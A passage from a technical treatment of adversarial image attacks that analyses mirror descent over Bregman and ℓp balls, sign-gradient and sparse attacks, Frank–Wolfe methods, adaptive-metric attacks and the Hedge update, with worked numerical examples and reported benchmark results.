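The ellipsoid only approximates the KL ball, and the approximation is worst for dark pixels. At ε = 0.002, the exact KL ball lets a pixel at 0.01 range from 0.0044 to 0.0170, and one at 0.81 from 0.754 to 0.868. Both can move further up than down because h curves less as brightness rises. Once ε reaches xᵢ, the attacker can make pixel i black, since D(0‖xᵢ) = xᵢ. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 cannot move, because any increase has infinite divergence, so large black areas of an image would stay fixed.

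None of the balls in the table solves the problem of telling a brighter image from a noisy one. For a uniform grey image at 0.5, adding 20 grey levels to half the pixels and subtracting 20 from the rest gives a generalised KL divergence only about 6% higher than adding 20 to every pixel. A sum of one-pixel functions has a diagonal Hessian, so it can't measure whether neighbouring pixels change together. The matrix P can, but it measures changes the same way in every image. Making the distinction depend on the image requires an h that is neither quadratic nor a sum over pixels.

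### Swapping the arguments

One could also define the set by D(x‖x′) ≤ ε, with the clean image in the first position. For small ε the two sets are almost the same, since both have the same Hessian H at x and so the same approximating ellipsoid. They differ more for larger ε. With the generalised KL divergence and ε = 0.02, a pixel at 0.01 can take values from 0 to 0.036 in the ordinary ball and from 0.0005 to 0.045 in the swapped ball. In the swapped ball, a non-black pixel can never become fully black, but a black pixel can brighten by up to ε.

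The swapped ball can also fail to be convex. With h = −log x on each pixel and the dark two-pixel image (0.1, 0.1) as the center, the images (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have a swapped divergence of 1.40, but their average, (0.55, 0.55), has 1.77. A swapped ball with ε = 1.5 therefore contains both images but not their average. A point may have several projections onto such a set, and the convergence results for mirror descent no longer apply.

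The swapped ball does become convex in dual coordinates. Cayton uses the identity

D(x‖x′) = D*(∇h(x′)‖∇h(x)),

where D* is the divergence built from the conjugate h*. The mirror map therefore turns a swapped ball for h into an ordinary ball for h*.

### The worst case of a linearised loss

For a small enough ball, the loss near x is roughly l(x) + ⟨g, x′ − x⟩, with g the gradient at the clean image. Ignoring pixel limits for the moment, the attacker wants to maximise ⟨g, x′ − x⟩ subject to D(x′‖x) ≤ ε. Introduce a multiplier λ > 0 for the constraint and set the gradient of ⟨g, x′ − x⟩ − λ[D(x′‖x) − ε] to zero. Since the gradient of D(x′‖x) in x′ is ∇h(x′) − ∇h(x), this gives

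∇h(x′) = ∇h(x) + s·g, with s = 1/λ.

The solution is found by mapping x to the dual space, moving along the gradient with step size s, and applying the inverse map. A mirror step from the clean image is the same computation with η in place of s. So with the right step size, a mirror step is the exact one-step attack on a Bregman ball.

The budget fixes s. Write x(s) for the image that the formula gives. Differentiating its divergence from x yields

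d/ds D(x(s)‖x) = s·gᵀ[∇²h(x(s))]⁻¹g,

which is positive for s > 0 whenever g is non-zero. The divergence grows steadily with s, and a bisection search finds the value at which it equals ε.

The three-point identity from the previous section confirms that this is the maximum. For any z in the ball, put y = x(s) in the identity. Since ∇h(y) − ∇h(x) = s·g and D(y‖x) = ε,

s⟨g, z − y⟩ = D(z‖x) − ε − D(z‖y) ≤ −D(z‖y) ≤ 0.

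No permitted z does better than y, and none does equally well unless z = y.

For the Euclidean ball the formula reduces to x + √(2ε)·g/‖g‖, a gradient step of fixed length. For the generalised KL ball the mirror map is the logarithm, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ exp(s·gᵢ) and the attack multiplies pixels instead of adding to them. Suppose two pixels at 0.81 and 0.01 each have a gradient of 1, and ε = 0.002. The Euclidean attack adds 0.045 to both, which makes the dark pixel more than five times as bright. The KL attack brightens both by 7.1%, to 0.867 and 0.0107. The linearised loss rises by 0.089 under the Euclidean attack and 0.058 under the KL attack, but the perturbation sets differ, so these figures do not show that either attack is stronger.

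Finance has an almost identical formula. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections*, look for the loss distribution close to a reference that maximises a measure of risk. In well-behaved cases, they apply φ′ to the reference quantile function, where φ is a convex function that corresponds to h. They then add the risk measure's weight function, divided by a multiplier that the budget determines, and apply the inverse of φ′. An extra operation keeps the quantile function from decreasing, a constraint that images don't have. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, had already found the worst expected loss over balls of probability distributions. The KL version reweights the outcomes exponentially. They knew of no earlier work that used Bregman balls for this purpose.

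Breuer and Csiszár also show that if the loss is bounded and its worst value has positive probability, then beyond a certain KL radius the worst distribution puts all its weight on that value. The equation for the exponential parameter then has no solution. An image attack has the same limiting case when pixels are restricted to [0, 1]. If the ball contains the image with each pixel at 1 where its gradient is positive and at 0 where it is negative, that image is the solution, and increasing ε doesn't change it.

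### How the gain depends on the budget

For small ε the formula simplifies. The displacement is about sH⁻¹g and its divergence about ½s²gᵀH⁻¹g. Setting this equal to ε gives s = √(2ε/(gᵀH⁻¹g)), so the rise in the linearised loss is

⟨g, x′ − x⟩ ≈ √(2ε·gᵀH⁻¹g).

In the two-pixel KL example, gᵀH⁻¹g = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the approximation gives √(0.004 × 0.82) = 0.0573, while the exact value is 0.0579. The square root appears because the divergence is quadratic near its centre, so doubling the gain requires four times the budget.

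The formula also separates the effect of the model, which enters through g, from that of the base function, which enters through H⁻¹. The matrix H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the set allows larger changes. With the generalised KL divergence, gᵀH⁻¹g is Σ xᵢgᵢ², so sensitivity at dark pixels adds little to the total. A model could therefore look robust on a KL ball simply because most of its weaknesses are at dark pixels.

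We can check the formula above against results on probability distributions. The entries of x′ must then sum to 1, so adding a constant to g has no effect, and for the KL divergence gᵀH⁻¹g becomes the variance of g under the clean distribution. The gain is therefore √(2ε) times the standard deviation of g. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also finds a standard deviation as the leading term, for a family of smooth divergences that includes KL. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) differentiates the worst-case expected loss with respect to the parameter that corresponds to s and gets the variance. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives a multiplier of √(θᵀΣθ/(2r)) for a KL ball of radius r, which is 1/s in the formula above with g replaced by θ, H⁻¹ by the covariance matrix Σ, and ε by r.

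### Projection onto the ball

A mirror step of arbitrary size can land at a point x* outside the ball, and the attacker then needs its Bregman projection, the point p of the ball with the smallest D(p‖x*). *Fast Kd-trees for the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and other Decomposable Bregman Divergences* (2025) records an inequality that holds for every z in a closed convex set:

D(z‖x*) ≥ D(z‖p) + D(p‖x*).

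Projection therefore never increases the attack's divergence from any permitted image, including the adversarial image the attack is meant to find. Setting z = p shows that no other point q of the ball satisfies the inequality for every z.

Leghettas and Püschel write that numerical methods for Bregman projection exist only for special sets, such as hyperplanes, that do not include their ball. But Cayton had already found an efficient method for a ball built from the same h as the projection, while working on fast search in databases. Minimise D(p‖x*) subject to D(p‖x) ≤ ε, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. Setting the gradient to zero gives

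∇h(p) − ∇h(x*) + λ[∇h(p) − ∇h(x)] = 0.

With θ = λ/(1 + λ), this becomes

∇h(p) = θ∇h(x) + (1 − θ)∇h(x*).

In the dual space, p lies on the straight segment between the images of x and x*. If x* is outside the ball, p also lies on the boundary, where D(p‖x) = ε. The same calculation that fixed s in the one-step attack shows that the divergence from x falls steadily as θ rises from 0 to 1, so bisection on θ finds p. Each round takes one evaluation of the inverse map and one of the divergence. If the inverse map is available, this reduces the projection from a problem in thousands of dimensions to a search over one number. For a learned h, the inverse map is approximate, and its error carries over to the projection.

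The first step of an attack that starts at x gives ∇h(x*) = ∇h(x) + ηg. If η is large enough to leave the ball, the projection shrinks ηg until the point is on the boundary. The result is ∇h(x) + s·g, the exact one-step attack, whichever such η is used. The choice among these step sizes affects only later iterations, in which the attack adds a new multiple of the gradient to its dual displacement from x and, if necessary, shrinks the total.

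### Searching the ordinary segment instead

A simpler method is to search the straight segment between x and x* in the space of images. Leghettas and Püschel use this heuristic, which needs no inverse map, but they warn that it may miss the closest point. In the Euclidean case the mirror map is the identity, so the two segments coincide and the heuristic is exact. The same holds for any quadratic h, because a linear map takes straight lines to straight lines. For other base functions, *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* treats the two paths as a dual pair of geodesics, and they generally meet the boundary of the ball at different points.

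An example with the generalised KL divergence starts from the image x = (0.01, 0.50) and uses a ball of radius ε = 0.106 around it. A first step with η = 1 and gradient g = (log 64, log 1.44) ≈ (4.16, 0.36) multiplies the pixels by 64 and 1.44, which gives x* = (0.64, 0.72). The midpoint of the segment from x to x* in the dual space corresponds to multiplying the pixels of x by the square roots of these factors, 8 and 1.2, which gives (0.08, 0.60). This point has a divergence of 0.106 from x, so it is the exact projection of x* onto the ball. The ordinary segment from x to x* leaves the ball at about (0.084, 0.526), where the dark pixel accounts for nearly all the divergence and the other pixel has hardly changed.

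The linearised loss rises by 0.328 at the exact projection and by 0.318 on the ordinary segment, a loss of 3%. If the attacker doubles η, the exact projection stays where it is, while the ordinary segment leads to (0.084, 0.501) and a rise of 0.310. The heuristic makes the attack depend on a step size that should not matter, and large steps push it towards whichever pixels the inverse map stretches most. With two pixels the cost is small. With thousands of them it could be larger, because a few stretched pixels can then crowd out many useful small changes. (The small-ε formula predicts a rise of only 0.225 here, so this ball is already too large for the ellipsoid approximation.)

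### Pixel limits

All of these solutions may contain pixel values below 0 or above 1. For a base function that is a sum over pixels, the repair is straightforward. Moving a pixel back towards its clean value always lowers its share of the divergence, so clipping keeps the image in the ball. It does leave part of the budget unused, as the two-pixel PGD example showed in the Euclidean case. To get the exact optimum, the attacker clips inside the search:

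x′ᵢ(s) = clip of (h′)⁻¹(h′(xᵢ) + s·gᵢ) to [0,1],

and raises s until the clipped image has divergence ε. Pixels that have reached a limit stay there while the others use up the rest of the budget. The exact projection onto the ball and the pixel range together works the same way, with clipping at each trial value of θ.

A suitable base function can remove the need for clipping. With x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x), the mirror map is log(x/(1 − x)), and its inverse is the logistic function, which returns values strictly between 0 and 1, so every step stays in the pixel range. But pixels at exactly 0 or 1 cannot change, and near-black and near-white ones change very little.

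Clipping can move an image out of the ball when h couples the pixels. Take the two-pixel matrix P again, with the image (0.95, 0.50) and ε = 0.01. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 gives (1.05, 0.60), which lies on the boundary of the ball. Clipping the first pixel to 1 leaves changes of 0.05 and 0.10, whose divergence is 0.01125. The clipped image is no further from the original in any ℓp norm, but it lies outside the ball because the two pixels no longer change by the same amount. Leghettas and Püschel's base function is a convolutional network that couples pixels in this way, and their algorithm clips after its line search without checking the divergence again, so its output may fall slightly outside the ball.

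Reversing the order avoids this. If the attacker clips x* first and then searches the ordinary segment back towards x, every point on the segment is a valid image, because the pixel range is convex and contains both ends. The search therefore stops at a point that satisfies both constraints. Shirian and Vadaei also clip first and project last for their ℓ1 budget, which is safe because projection onto an ℓ1 ball only shrinks each pixel's change. For a non-quadratic h that couples pixels, the dual segment between two valid images can pass through invalid ones, so the exact projection onto the ball may not be a valid image. Finding the closest point that satisfies both constraints then requires a general convex solver.

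## Sign-gradient and sparse attacks compared with mirror descent

For ℓ∞ balls, the attack that most researchers call PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, instead of taking the gradient step of Euclidean mirror descent. This rule comes from steepest ascent, which takes the move that most increases the linearised loss among all moves up to a fixed length in a chosen norm. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe PGD this way for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

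### Steepest ascent and the dual norm

The steepest-ascent step of length ε is the v that maximises ⟨g, v⟩ subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε. This step raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖⁎. The dual norm ‖g‖⁎, which also appears in the convergence bounds, is the largest rise that a move of length 1 can produce. Take g = (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) and ε = 0.1.

In the ℓ∞ norm, each entry of v can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, independently of the others. The rise is largest when each entry is 0.1 with the sign of its gradient, so v = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The rise is then 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4 + 1.2) = 0.19, where the sum in parentheses is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

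In the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨g, v⟩ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, with equality only when v points in the same direction as g. The best move is εg/‖g‖₂ = (0.023, −0.031, 0.092), and the loss rises by 0.13. This is a Euclidean mirror step with η = ε/‖g‖₂.

An ℓ1 constraint limits the total absolute change across all pixels, here to 0.1. Each unit of change to pixel i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker should put the whole change on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. The step is (0, 0, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.12.

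Between these cases, Hölder's inequality gives the step for any ℓq norm with 1 < q < ∞. Its dual is the ℓp norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and

vᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_p)^(p−1).

| Norm | Dual norm | Step of length 0.1 | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | (0, 0, 0.100) | 0.120 |
| ℓ1.5 | ℓ3 | (0.006, −0.011, 0.097) | 0.122 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | (0.023, −0.031, 0.092) | 0.130 |
| ℓ10 | ℓ10/9 | (0.082, −0.085, 0.096) | 0.174 |
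| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) | 0.190 |

The rise grows down the table because, at equal radius, each ball contains the one above it.

### Attacks that use the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single ℓ∞ step of length ε from the clean image. Iterative FGSM takes T steps of length ε/T, which can't leave the ball. Sign-gradient PGD starts from a random point, lets the attacker choose the step size, and clips. Clipping is the exact projection because the ℓ∞ ball and the pixel range are both boxes.

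A single raw gradient step from the clean image, if it is long enough, becomes the FGSM step after clipping to the ball. With η = 1/3, the raw step moves the three pixels by 0.1, −0.133 and 0.4, and clipping gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the FGSM step. Any larger η gives the same result. The two rules differ when the steps are short. Taking the sign also removes the scale of the gradient, which can be tiny. In the two-pixel model used earlier, the gradient shrinks from (1.08, −0.81) to (0.004, −0.003) when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.999.

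Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that the sign of the gradient is the gradient with each entry divided by its own magnitude. So if no entry is zero, a sign step is a preconditioned step with P = diag(|g₁|, …, |gₙ|). In mirror descent terms, the attacker uses the quadratic base function ½Σ|gᵢ|xᵢ² and replaces it at every iteration after seeing the gradient, so the convergence theorems for a fixed base function h do not cover this.

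Sign steps can fail even on easy problems. Suppose the attacker wants to maximise −|δ₁ − δ₂| − ½|δ₁ + δ₂|, a concave function with its maximum of 0 at δ = (0, 0). The first term dominates the gradient, so the two signs are always opposite and δ₁ + δ₂ never changes. From (0.03, 0.01) with η = 0.004, the attack eventually alternates between (0.022, 0.018) and (0.018, 0.022), where the value is −0.024. Smaller steps can't reach the maximum either, because δ₁ + δ₂ stays at 0.04. Raw gradient steps of suitably decreasing size do converge to it.

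Discarding the gradient magnitudes may also weaken attacks in practice. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) analyse why earlier attempts to use raw gradients failed, and propose a raw-gradient attack that outperformed sign-gradient PGD in various settings without extra computation.

### Mirror descent with a squared ℓq norm

For the perturbation δ = x′ − x, the function h(δ) = ½‖δ‖_q², with 1 < q < ∞, is a fixed base function with ℓq geometry. Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* that mirror descent with this h is called the "p-norm algorithm". Both h and its gradient are zero at δ = 0, so D(δ‖0) = ½‖δ‖_q². The Bregman ball D(δ‖0) ≤ ½ε² is therefore exactly the ℓq ball of radius ε. Bregman balls around other perturbations generally have other shapes unless q = 2.

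The conjugate of h is ½‖z‖_p², and the two maps are

- mirror map: zᵢ = sign(δᵢ)|δᵢ|^(q−1) ‖δ‖_q^(2−q),
- inverse map: δᵢ = sign(zᵢ)|zᵢ|^(p−1) ‖z‖_p^(2−p).

When the attack starts from δ = 0, the first dual point is z = ηg. The inverse map turns this point into the steepest-ascent step in the ℓq norm, with length η‖g‖_p.

The two methods differ at the second step. Without a projection between steps, mirror descent adds the gradients in the dual space and applies the inverse map to their sum, whereas steepest ascent applies the inverse map to each gradient separately and adds the results. With q = 4/3, p is 4 and the inverse map cubes each entry before rescaling. Let η = 0.1 and the second gradient be (0.3, −0.4, −0.9), so the third pixel's gradient has reversed.

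| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two gradients | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| δ after two mirror steps | 0.029 | −0.069 | 0.004 |
| δ after two steepest-ascent steps | 0.005 | −0.012 | 0.031 |

Mirror descent now puts most of the change on the second pixel, whose gradient was modest but consistent. Steepest ascent still puts most of it on the third pixel, because cubing made the largest entry of the first gradient dominate before the reversal could cancel it.

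In general, no choice of h turns steepest ascent into mirror descent. Steepest ascent penalises a step by ½‖x′ − x‖², which is symmetric in x and x′, and a symmetric Bregman divergence must be quadratic. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that this difference can change which solution an algorithm reaches. They fitted linear models with more weights than data points, so that many solutions had zero loss. When mirror descent reached zero loss, it found the solution with the smallest divergence from the starting point, whatever the step sizes. With steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm, the solution depended on the step size and was not the closest one to the starting point, even in the limit of tiny steps.

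For this h, the attacker can project onto the ℓq ball by scaling δ back to length ε. This works because the ball's centre maps to zero, so the dual segment that contains the exact projection consists of multiples of z, and multiplying z by a constant multiplies δ by the same constant. The scaling also shrinks the stored sum of gradients, so older gradients count for less with each projection. A variant that *MirrorCBO* (2025) calls lazy mirror descent, or dual averaging, keeps the unprojected sum instead. Once that sum maps to a point outside the ball, the lazy iterate is the steepest-ascent step of length ε for the sum of all gradients so far.

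Neither ½‖δ‖₁² nor ½‖δ‖∞², the two ends of the family, is a valid base function. The first has a kink wherever some entries are zero and others are not, and it is not strictly convex because it takes the same value at (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and their midpoint. The second is not strictly convex either, because it is constant between (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.05). Without strict convexity, several perturbations correspond to one dual point, so the inverse map is undefined.

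As q grows, the inverse map approaches sign(zᵢ)‖z‖₁, so the lazy iterate at the boundary approaches ε times the sign of the summed gradients. Sign-gradient PGD instead sums the signs of the individual gradients. In the example, the third pixel's gradients sum to 0.3, so the limiting mirror attack keeps it at +ε, but their signs cancel, so PGD returns the pixel to its clean value.

As q approaches 1, the inverse map concentrates the change on the largest entry of z. With Ben-Tal and colleagues' q of about 1.12, p is about 9, and an entry of z half as large as the maximum gets less than 1/250 of the largest change. Squared-norm base functions with q ≤ 2 are strongly convex in the ℓq norm with constant q − 1. This constant tends to zero as q approaches 1, so the convergence bounds would fail at q = 1.

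Sun and colleagues prefer h(δ) = ‖δ‖_q^q/q for training because it allows separate updates for each coordinate. Its Bregman balls around zero are again ℓq balls, and its first step has the same direction but a different length. Mirror descent can also help without gradients. A non-Euclidean version in *Mirror Descent Linearized Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Nonconvex Constrained Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) cut the median number of queries on handwritten digits to about a third.

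### Sparse attacks and pixel limits

Steepest ascent in the ℓ1 norm changes one pixel value per iteration. A hundred iterations can therefore alter at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and fewer if the same value has the largest gradient more than once. Tramèr and Boneh found this too slow for adversarial training, which runs an attack on every batch.

The sparse ℓ1 descent attack, SLIDE, changes the k values whose gradients are largest in magnitude by equal amounts, each in the direction of its gradient's sign, then projects onto the ℓ1 ball. It skips pixels already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range. With k = 2 and a step of length 0.1, the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) gives the step (0, −0.05, 0.05). This raises the linearised loss by only 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the one-coordinate step, but many small changes can raise the real loss more per iteration when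 it is curved. On undefended models, with a suitable k, SLIDE reached much higher losses than one-coordinate PGD in runs of up to 1,000 steps.

SLIDE's step is also a steepest-ascent step among moves that satisfy both an ℓ1 limit of 0.1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1/k. The pixel range imposes a similar cap on each entry. In *Mind the box*, Croce and Hein derive the steepest step for the ℓ1 ball together with the range [0, 1]. The attacker ranks the pixels by gradient size and moves each in turn to 0 or 1 until the ℓ1 budget runs out.

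For the image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the same gradient and a budget of 0.5, the third pixel can rise by only 0.1 before reaching 1. The remaining 0.4 darkens the second pixel, so the step is (0, −0.4, 0.1). For pixel values drawn uniformly at random and the usual radius of 12, the step changes about 25 values on average. The true steepest step is therefore less sparse than the textbook ℓ1 step, which partly justifies SLIDE.

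Pixel limits affect the projection as well. Suppose an attack on this image has reached a change of (0.1, −0.3, 0.6). Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 subtracts 0.2 from each magnitude, stopping at zero, and gives (0, −0.1, 0.4). Clipping to the pixel limits then leaves (0, −0.1, 0.1), which uses only 0.2 of the 0.5 budget. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel limits is (0.1, −0.3, 0.1), because capping the third change at 0.1 is enough to bring the total down to 0.5. Croce and Hein show that the exact projection takes O(n log n) operations, the same order as projection onto the ball alone.

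ℓ1-APGD combines this projection with steps whose sparsity varies during the attack. At first, each step changes a fifth of the pixel values. At regular checkpoints, the attack resets the number of values changed per step to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far, and it shortens the steps if the number per step has stopped falling. The stronger version spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, then 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest in the intended ball of radius ε.

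With 100 iterations at radius 12, one ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 32.3% accuracy under SLIDE and 27.1% under the new attack, ℓ1-APGD. ℓ1-APGD beat all its competitors on 11 of 12 models. On the other model, whose gradients are known to be misleading, a gradient-free attack did best.

The sparsity of the attack also matters in adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh's model overfitted to the attack when k was fixed, so they drew k at random each time, from 0.5% to 20% of the pixel values. Croce and Hein trained on ℓ1-APGD and obtained 59.7% robust accuracy at radius 12 in their harshest evaluation, 7.9 points above the next best model. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that standard ℓ1 PGD fails in training because its examples all have similar sparsity.

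A better step can't make up for an uninformative gradient. Tramèr and Boneh tested a handwritten-digit network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which had learned to ignore changes of less than 0.3 to a black pixel. SLIDE left it with 66.9% accuracy, while an attack that used no gradients reduced it to 15.0%. The gradient at the clean image hardly indicates which black pixels are worth a large change, and every step compared here starts from that gradient, whatever its norm or base function.

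### Frank–Wolfe attacks

The Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained optimisation, avoids projection altogether. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient g at xᵗ.
2. Find the point s of S(x) that maximises ⟨g, s⟩.
3. Move part of the way there: xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + γ(s − xᵗ), with γ between 0 and 1.

The new point lies on a segment between two permitted images, so it is permitted whenever S(x) is convex. For an ℓ∞ ball, s is the clean image plus ε·sign(g), clipped to the pixel range. For an ℓ1 ball with pixel limits, s comes from the ranking procedure above. The second step also gives the maximum of ⟨g, s − xᵗ⟩, the test for a false stop described earlier, with almost no extra computation.

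The method has no base function, and only the shape of S(x) determines the direction of its steps. After several iterations, the image is a weighted average of the starting point and the corners or other extreme points it has stepped toward, whereas mirror descent accumulates gradients before mapping them back. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) adds momentum, a running combination of past gradients, and proves a convergence rate of O(1/√T) for non-concave losses.

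Experiments with Frank–Wolfe attacks have had mixed results. Tramèr and Boneh found that an ℓ1 Frank–Wolfe attack did much worse than SLIDE, and attributed this to step sizes that shrank like 1/t and gave too much weight to the first few moves. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), plain Frank–Wolfe reduced accuracy more than PGD on every model and dataset tested. It also beat two more elaborate Frank–Wolfe methods, possibly because those produced extremely sparse perturbations. The two findings are compatible, since the 2025 comparison did not include SLIDE.

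### Adapting the metric at each step

If the sign step rescales the gradient by its current magnitude, an attacker can instead rescale it by an average over past iterations. Tao and colleagues do this in two ways. Their first attack divides each gradient entry by the root mean square of its past values, as the training algorithm AdaGrad does. The second, AdaMI, starts from MI-FGSM, a sign attack with momentum. It keeps a momentum vector m and a running average v of the squares of m:

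- m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁,
- vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)mᵢ²,
- xᵢ ← xᵢ + αmᵢ/√vᵢ, followed by clipping.

With β = 0, √vᵢ equals |mᵢ| and the update is the sign step of MI-FGSM. A small constant added to v prevents division by zero.

The AdaGrad attack is exactly a mirror step whose base function h changes at each iteration. Here h is ½Σ√vᵢ xᵢ², where v is now the average squared gradient. Clipping is the right projection because h is a sum over pixels and the permitted set is a box. AdaMI has the same form but replaces the current gradient with m. As a sum of gradients, m also belongs to the dual space, but the step is no longer the standard mirror step on the loss.

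Tao and colleagues computed attacks on a ResNet-34 network for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10 iterations at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and also tested them on other networks. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified. Its last column shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical measure of how far the altered images depart from the originals (lower is better). NCS is a stronger momentum attack, and AdaNCS adds the adaptive matrix to it.

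| Attack | ResNet-34 | Inception-v3 | Swin-T | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign PGD | 98.7 | 20.5 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| AdaGrad | 99.8 | 21.4 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 30.3 |
| AdaMI | 100.0 | 38.4 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| NCS | 100.0 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
| AdaNCS | 100.0 | 64.5 | 52.2 | 63.5 |

On ResNet-34 itself there was almost no room for improvement. On the other two networks the adaptive matrix added one to three points, and it also did better in most of the paper's other comparisons. However, FID rose in all three pairs, a drawback the paper plays down. In a harder test, with full access to the model, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.3% of questions about clean images correctly, compared with 22.1% under PGD and 18.5% under AdaMI.

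The theory behind AdaMI is weaker than the experiments. The convergence theorem assumes that the loss is concave in the image, but this fails even for the two-pixel model, whose loss is convex. The detailed proof also covers only a version without the adaptive matrix, though the paper argues that extending the proof to include it is routine.

Some recent gains have come without changing the metric. Auto-PGD (APGD), one of the attacks in AutoAttack, adjusts the step size during the run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) keeps APGD's update and projection but changes the loss. Variant A starts with cross-entropy, then switches to a loss based on the gap between the true label's raw score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the first- and third-highest scores. Variant A+ adds a few early steps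 that push the image away from its tenth most likely class, and Variant B uses the two losses in the opposite order.

On a CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, standard APGD left 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.23% with the score-based loss. Variant A left 67.67%, A+ 67.44% and B 69.55%. A targeted APGD attack, which tries several wrong labels in turn, left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds, compared with 275 for A+. The variants keep APGD's ℓ∞ sign step, which implicitly rescales by the current gradient, and improve the attack by changing the gradient used in that step. None of them introduces a new h.

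## The Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hedge update

Some attacks choose weights instead of pixel values, such as the weight on each possible replacement word or each kind of perturbation. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a point in the probability simplex. On this set, mirror descent with the KL divergence reduces to the Hedge update, which multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

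### From negative entropy to Hedge

The base function is the negative entropy, h(x) = Σ xᵢ log xᵢ. The four steps of mirror descent, in ascent form, are then as follows.

1. Mirror map: zᵢ = 1 + log xᵢ.
2. Gradient step: wᵢ = 1 + log xᵢ + ηgᵢ.
3. Inverse map: uᵢ = exp(wᵢ − 1) = xᵢ exp(ηgᵢ).
4. KL projection of u onto the simplex.

The entries of u need not sum to 1, so the projection minimises the generalised divergence Σ [pᵢ log(pᵢ/uᵢ) − pᵢ + uᵢ] subject to Σ pᵢ = 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives log(pᵢ/uᵢ) = μ, with the same multiplier μ for every i. Every pᵢ is therefore the same multiple of uᵢ, and the constraint fixes that multiple at 1/Σ uⱼ. The entries of u are positive, so no weight can become negative. The full update is

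xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = xᵢᵗ exp(ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼᵗ exp(ηgⱼ).

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) starts instead from the one-line form, with mixture weights that maximise a log-likelihood. *MirrorCBO* builds the simplex constraint into the base function, so the inverse map is the softmax, exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ), and no separate projection is needed. The gradient of negative entropy takes every real value, as *Bandits in Flux* (2026) verifies, so the step never fails the way a long step with −log x can.

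Adding a constant to every gradient entry doesn't change the update, because the rescaling cancels it. Each step multiplies the ratio of weights i and j by exp(η(gᵢ − gⱼ)), so two weights with equal gradients keep their ratio. After several steps with the same η, the weights are proportional to xᵢ⁰ exp(ηGᵢ), where G is the sum of all the gradients so far. The ordinary and lazy versions of mirror descent therefore give the same weights here, although they differ for an ℓq ball. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes the same equivalence in online-learning terms, where the lazy version is called "follow the regularised leader".

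### Expert advice and the regret bound

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published Hedge in 1997, in the paper that also introduced the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. A learner assigns weights that sum to 1 to n experts. In each round, every expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the weighted average. The learner then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The average is linear in the weights, so its gradient is the list of the experts' losses, and Hedge is the update above with the sign reversed. In the same year, Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth studied the update under the name exponentiated gradient for fitting linear predictors, where the gradient comes from a general loss. Ghai, Hazan and Singer (2019), in *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent*, note that researchers in several fields have rediscovered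 such multiplicative updates.

The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice of weights in hindsight. For mirror descent with a base function that is strongly convex with constant ρ, Ghai and colleagues prove that after T rounds

regret ≤ D(x*‖x¹)/η + (η/2ρ) Σ ‖gᵗ‖⁎²,

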